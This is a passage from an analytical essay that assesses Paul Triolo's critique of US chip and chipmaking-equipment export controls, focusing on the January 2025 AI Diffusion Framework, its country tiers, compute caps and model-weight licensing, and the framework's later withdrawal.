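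Allen does find one clear drawback, which is that the three American toolmakers increasingly supplied China from factories abroad. Their equipment sales to China were 1.6 times the value of US exports of such equipment there in 2021, and 3.1 times by 2024. The December rules removed much of the legal advantage of supplying China from abroad, but probably too late to bring those factories back.

Some supporters of the controls cite toolmakers' share prices as evidence that the companies are fine. Triolo replied in American Affairs that today's price has little to do with long-term performance, which depends on research budgets and access to big markets. That is a fair reply, but the New York Fed's $130 billion figure, the largest in a study Triolo recommends, is also a measure of share prices. It is a better measure because it isolates the weeks around each announcement, but if he thinks we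 can learn almost nothing from share prices, he has to discount this figure too.

The controls probably slowed American toolmakers' growth in China somewhat and gave their Chinese competitors more willing customers, but the evidence through 2024 does not show that they crippled the American companies.

### Moving the line to 3 or 2 nanometres

Triolo points out that the October 2022 controls treated 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced when the leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. He would now draw the line at 3 or 2 nanometres, the industry's frontier, and notes that Chinese companies have passed the old limits anyway.

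Triolo is right about the word "advanced", but BIS did not need to draw the line at the frontier. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips at 7 nanometres, and TSMC made the H20 and H200 at 5. A line at 3 would let American companies equip Chinese factories to make the kind of chips the other controls are meant to keep from China. Starting well above 7 also makes sense because many machines that work at 7 nanometres also work at 28, and industry sources told CSIS that Chinese companies had used shell companies to deceive American exporters.

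SMIC got past the limit, but the controls were evidently still holding down the number of chips China could make. SMIC once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but in late 2024 its output was still in the low tens of thousands. In November 2024, Triolo wrote that most industry observers thought SMIC could not get beyond 5 nanometres with its existing lithography machines, and that trouble with foreign tools had probably slowed production of one Huawei AI chip.

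His proposal also leaves open what would happen to EUV machines. Even Reinsch and colleagues, who oppose broad limits on equipment, call EUV a prime example of a control that works, because only ASML makes the machines. They would stop restricting tools that China can buy elsewhere or soon make itself, which is a more defensible criterion than a node number.

Many in Washington want tighter controls. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that restricting individual companies had some effect, but that Chinese buyers evaded the restrictions by disguising who they were. The next month, former Biden official Chris McGuire argued for stronger equipment controls in testimony published as *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025).

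### Lifting the memory controls

Triolo would remove all controls on memory, including those on the machines used to make it, and reconsider YMTC's place on the Entity List. He says the 2022 limits for DRAM and NAND were never set at the cutting edge. AI data centres have since pushed demand for memory to record levels, while the controls hold back Chinese producers and make it harder for Samsung and SK Hynix to expand their factories in China. To let the Korean companies expand, Washington must license machines that far exceed the limits it applies to Chinese companies.

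He is particularly scornful of the case against YMTC. BIS said the company might supply Huawei with NAND, which Triolo takes to mean memory for ordinary consumer devices such as smartphones. CSIS gives another reason, that YMTC had spent years helping to develop Chinese alternatives to American equipment. Triolo doesn't address that, although he blames the controls for the development of such alternatives.

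The bigger difficulty with Triolo's claim that the memory controls "serve no national security use" is that HBM is made from DRAM. In November 2024 he wrote that a lack of new HBM would keep limiting Huawei's AI processors, so the controls do have a security use if slowing Chinese AI is a security aim at all. A Chinese company could also make considerable progress in memory without EUV, since Micron was still competitive before it adopted EUV. Getting the other machines is therefore one of the main barriers left.

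BIS let CXMT keep buying foreign equipment, and the company's capacity rose from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024. It was preparing to mass-produce HBM2, or had already begun. CSIS warns that this access gave CXMT the machines and experience to become China's HBM supplier. But cutting it off would have given Chinese toolmakers a large site to test their equipment, as Triolo warns. Lifting only the controls on NAND would avoid some of this tradeoff and still address many of Triolo's complaints, but he asks for much more.

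### China's mineral restrictions

Triolo also counts Chinese retaliation among the harms of the controls. He argues that they forced Beijing to "finally get serious" about restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which American industry needs for products ranging from cars to missile guidance systems. The timing of some restrictions supports his argument better than the timing of others.

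In July 2023, nine months after the first big US package, China began to require licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, as CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS published the new rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, almost certainly in response.

The licensing system for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, which Triolo stresses most, is less clearly a response to chip controls. China introduced it on 4 April 2025, the same day it announced retaliatory tariffs and two days after President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. Chip controls may have been why Beijing had the system ready, since Triolo says preparations began in 2022. But the tariffs were the more immediate provocation, and Beijing might have used the same system in a trade war unrelated to chips.

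Chip policy played a more visible part that autumn. In late September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on the list. On 9 October China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls. Both governments later suspended these measures, but the Affiliates Rule had already added to a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner.

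Triolo's best evidence is the design of the Chinese system, which copies American end-use controls and, following American precedent, claims authority over goods outside the country. He puts the eventual cost of replacing Chinese supplies at hundreds of billions of dollars, but some of that cost is due to the tariffs, and some to a dependence on China that was already risky. He also expects the Chinese system to constrain the United States for a decade, so relaxing the chip controls now might undo little of the damage they caused.

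## The January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework: worldwide licensing of AI chips

The October 2023 and December 2024 rules mainly limited what China could buy. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that also limited what most other countries could buy. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted close allies and small orders. It also controlled the export of some AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule two days earlier, so arguments about its effects are largely about what it would have done.

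### Three groups of countries

The rule covered the same chips as the upper tier of the 2023 test. The big change was in the countries.

| Group | Members | Sales of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including the UK, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for companies headquartered in the group, if they certify that they will follow certain conditions |
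| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | Licence needed for all but small orders, with a cap for each country |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS capped each middle-group country at a cumulative 790 million units of total processing performance from 2025 through 2027. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,824 (about 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second, multiplied by 8), so the cap was roughly 50,000 H100s. They would have cost about $1.25 billion, according to the CSIS paper *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025). BIS could double the cap for a country whose government agreed to protect the chips.

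The cap measured computing power, so a country could buy fewer chips if it chose newer, more powerful ones. Harithas converts the cap to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 GB300s. That fixed amount of computing power would shrink each year relative to the largest data centres as they grew.

In early 2025, 50,000 H100s was still a lot of computing power. A country that put them all in one data centre and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would need about two months to do 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation BIS used to define the most advanced models.

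The cap also had large exceptions. Any company in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's total. Companies that passed a security review could get far more through one of two authorisations:

- A company from a middle-group country, or one operating there, could apply to build up its own allowance in each country. This rose from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, over six times the national cap. BIS set it to stay about a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models.
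- A company from the United States or an allied country could apply for permission to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. US companies also had to keep at least half at home.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that neither allowance counted against the host country's cap. The rule was therefore looser than the 50,000-chip figure suggests, at least for countries that could attract an approved company.

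### The control on model weights

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer kept them private and training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Companies headquartered in allied countries could receive such weights without a licence if they met security standards, but applications for other recipients faced a presumption of denial. People everywhere could still use the models over the internet.

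BIS did not restrict open-weight models, and it exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one. The exemption makes sense, since nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free to download. But if open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI found in 2026, most closed models would have fallen outside the control within months of their release. Harithas adds that the rule gave developers in the middle group a reason to publish their weights, because publication removed the need for a licence.

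### Washington as "the AI decider"

Triolo's firm, DGA Group, criticised the rule in *AI Pulse* (2025), an unsigned February newsletter that lists him as a contact. *AI Pulse* said BIS had acted unilaterally and largely without industry input to "position the U.S. as the AI decider". It objected to officials in Washington choosing which countries could use advanced hardware to develop their economies.

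The complaint about process is mostly fair. BIS describes a year of work with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies, but no similar effort with companies, and it invited public comments only after issuing the rule, as the law allowed. In its discussion of regulatory costs, BIS quantified only the paperwork, which it expected to grow by 800 submissions. Yet Harithas counts 19 requirements for a company seeking the worldwide authorisation, from vetting staff to disposing of old chips. This gave Triolo another example of the missing cost-benefit analysis he had complained about.

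Triolo also has a strong case that US controls had expanded. The rule added countries to the licensing system and AI model weights to the list of controlled goods. Even Janet Egan, a CNAS researcher who largely supported the rule, contrasted it with the older "small yard, high fence" approach of choosing specific countries to control.

In the Lawfare podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), Egan and Heim, a researcher at RAND, explained the reasons for the rule. Heim described two gaps in the earlier controls. Smugglers could send chips to one of China's neighbours and then across the border, and Chinese companies could use chips remotely in foreign data centres. A licence for the middle group would let BIS ask who was buying the chips and who would use them.

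Both also thought the rule was more transparent than the system it replaced. Since October 2023, chip sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had required licences, to which officials could attach unpublished conditions. Microsoft's plan to build data centres with G42, an Emirati technology company, had required lengthy private negotiations. Under the new rule, the conditions were public and approved companies could import chips without a licence for each shipment. The rule might well have been an improvement for some Gulf buyers.

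Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, wanted the government to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent in April, warned that a delay would give China time to smuggle in chips through other countries. It also argued that AI data centres could move abroad as chip factories had, when the US share of world chip production fell from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and gains if they have fewer chips, so its view needs the same caution as that of a consultant to chip companies.

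The worry about data centres was more about future growth than current capacity. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Harithas, the United States already had over half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and together with the allied group it had more than three quarters. The company limits would therefore have roughly preserved the existing distribution. They would have mattered most in fast-growing markets such as Malaysia, which had been on course to become the third-largest data centre country by 2026.

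### Would other countries turn to China?

The most common objection was that countries denied American chips would buy Chinese ones. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counted about 150 countries in the middle group and predicted that the rule would reduce demand for US chips and encourage those countries to build computing systems without them. Triolo similarly argues that a ban creates customers for Chinese toolmakers.

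Heim replied that the rival had little to sell. He put Huawei's best AI chip at least four years behind Nvidia's, with worse software and limited production. Among the 250 models with known hardware in an Epoch AI database of about 800, he found two trained on Huawei chips. He also said that people should check again every year. Heim's argument still held almost two years later, judging by the estimates of Huawei's 2026 output that Feith cites.

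Egan accepted that the rule could damage trust in American technology, but doubted that other countries would pay to replace it. She noted that the United States had complained for eight or nine years about relying on China for critical minerals without doing much about it. That comparison is less reassuring than it was in January 2025, because China's restrictions later that year gave the United States a much stronger reason to pay for other supplies. A chip cap might have had a similar effect on India or the Gulf states.

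Harithas thinks a slower change was more likely. Middle-group countries might build a modest set of their own AI systems using open-weight models, many of them Chinese. This could happen despite Huawei's weakness, because a country can run a Chinese model on American chips. The United States would lose influence, but the industry would not lose chip sales as it had feared.

### Compute governance and foreign clouds

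Triolo made his broadest case against the rule in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025, after the rule was withdrawn. He argues that the rule grew out of compute governance, the idea of steering AI development by controlling access to computing hardware. In his account, researchers who worried about AI misuse popularised the idea, and its target narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. He says donors linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks, funded both Anthropic and a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He adds that former staff of the think tank then worked on Biden's export controls.

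The rule's text supports the connection to compute governance. BIS calls the amount of computation used in training a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and cites AI researchers' evidence. But who funded the early work on this idea doesn't make it wrong. The rule also doesn't fit Triolo's complaint that the target had narrowed to China, because BIS applied the controls worldwide and also wanted to keep model weights from terrorists who might use them to make weapons. Triolo concedes that the early researchers may have been right to worry about such groups.

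Triolo would have a stronger argument if he criticized the use of training computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities. More computation usually makes a better model if the design stays the same, but designs improve, and Chinese developers have done well partly through efficient engineering. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would miss a dangerous model trained with fewer. Triolo notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage from a breakthrough in algorithms than from controlling most of the world's computing power. BIS said it would consider better measures if they became available.

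BIS justified the rule partly by the military uses of AI, but Triolo says there is no evidence that Chinese companies with military ties would ever use foreign clouds for work involving sensitive data. "No government would allow this," he writes. He adds that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military.

Triolo is probably right about sensitive data, but training a general-purpose model doesn't require any. A civilian company could train one in Malaysia on public text and send the weights to China, where the military could adapt the model on its own computers. BIS anticipated this sort of transfer, warning cloud companies that training an advanced model for a customer headquartered outside the allied group created a substantial risk that the weights would be exported without a licence. Triolo considers the military only as a cloud customer,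 so his argument doesn't cover its later use of a model trained by someone else.

### The "hundreds of billions" in losses

Triolo writes that the pursuit of compute chokepoints has disrupted the whole AI chip industry, at a cost of "hundreds of billions of dollars". He names Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and several toolmakers among those harmed. He gives no source, period or method for the figure, and does not say whether he means lost sales, profits or market value.

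The closest published estimates, $130 billion from the New York Fed study and $77 billion from Long, are smaller, and neither measures the total cost of the controls. Triolo says the consequences will continue over the next decade, and lost sales might reach hundreds of billions of dollars in that time. But the figure would then be a forecast, and it would depend on what Beijing let Chinese companies buy.

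Very little of Triolo's total can come from the diffusion rule. Companies may have postponed projects or paid lawyers to study it, but they never had to comply with its main requirements. His figure covers the controls as a whole and provides almost no evidence about whether this rule would have been worth its cost.

### AI safety talks with China

The essay also argues that American policy has blocked progress towards international rules for AI safety, because no such rules can work without China. In January 2025, Triolo and Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, had made the related argument in MIT Technology Review that an AI arms race between the two countries could have no winners. Triolo worries that each government will fear the other is about to build an AI that gives it a decisive advantage. Either government might then attack data centres, or Beijing might move against Taiwan,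 where TSMC makes the most advanced chips.

He proposes regular US–China talks on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and suggests that loosening controls on chips for inference could build trust. He also wants to revive the international summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, with both countries taking full part, and to open the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, to Chinese companies.

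These are mostly sensible proposals, but his evidence that export controls prevent such cooperation is mixed. He reports that Chinese researchers joined Americans at a meeting in Singapore that produced a shared list of safety research priorities in May 2025, more than two years after the controls began. But no leading Chinese AI company attended, and he says US blacklists had complicated Chinese organisations' participation in conferences. Controls can make talks harder without preventing them. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties while Western countries still restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc.

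Looser controls could also either ease tensions, by convincing Beijing that Washington was not trying to hold it back, or raise them, by bringing the two countries' models closer together and making each side more afraid of losing. Triolo doesn't explain why he expects tensions to ease.

He also wants the whole industry to move to open weights, since secrecy makes it harder to judge how close anyone is to a breakthrough. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his aims, because a developer cannot take back weights it has published, and terrorists could download them as easily as safety researchers could.

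### Amending the tiers or dropping them

A week before the rule was due to take effect, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued for keeping the country groups and fixing the details. It proposed adding Israel, Switzerland and the entire EU to the favoured group, raising India's cap and telling other countries how they might move up. It also proposed dropping the 7 per cent limit on approved cloud companies, because the 25 per cent limit and the security rules already achieved most of its purpose.

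Carnegie wanted to make one part of the framework stricter by cutting the licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s per company to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies. At the higher limit, thirty of them could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, more than the whole national cap.

Carnegie wanted to keep the groups mainly because controls on a few countries tend to move smuggling elsewhere. BIS restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Separate deals with each government would also overwhelm officials, who had spent months on the G42 negotiations alone. This is a better answer to Triolo than a defence of the original rule, because Carnegie accepts that the rule treated friendly countries badly and still explains why some worldwide system might be necessary.

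The administration chose to drop the rule. On 13 May, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said the next one would be much simpler, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports. The industry's complaints were largely the same. But the withdrawal appears to have reopened the gap that let Chinese companies train models on American companies' clouds, according to the National Law Review.

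Triolo expected a replacement later in 2025 that would probably include "a global licensing regime for advanced GPUs", along with agreements between governments and stricter checks on customers. Washington had not introduced such a regime by late 2026 and put more effort into promoting exports. In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched a programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). It later asked companies for proposals that officials could promote to allies, CyberScoop reports. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also relaxed its policy on some sales to China. Triolo was right that the government would stay involved in deciding where American AI systems went, but wrong about the method. His forecast of the December 2024 package was much more accurate, perhaps because he made it only twelve days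 before the package was published.

The old rule had an odd legal status. In July 2026 the official record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) still linked it to an agenda item titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf said in Tom’s Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* that the administration was "just simply not enforcing" the rule, which he distinguished from the rule's legal status. Wolf thinks companies making billion-dollar investments can no longer count on coherent policy from Washington. Triolo had wanted rules that companies could plan around, and the withdrawal did not provide them.
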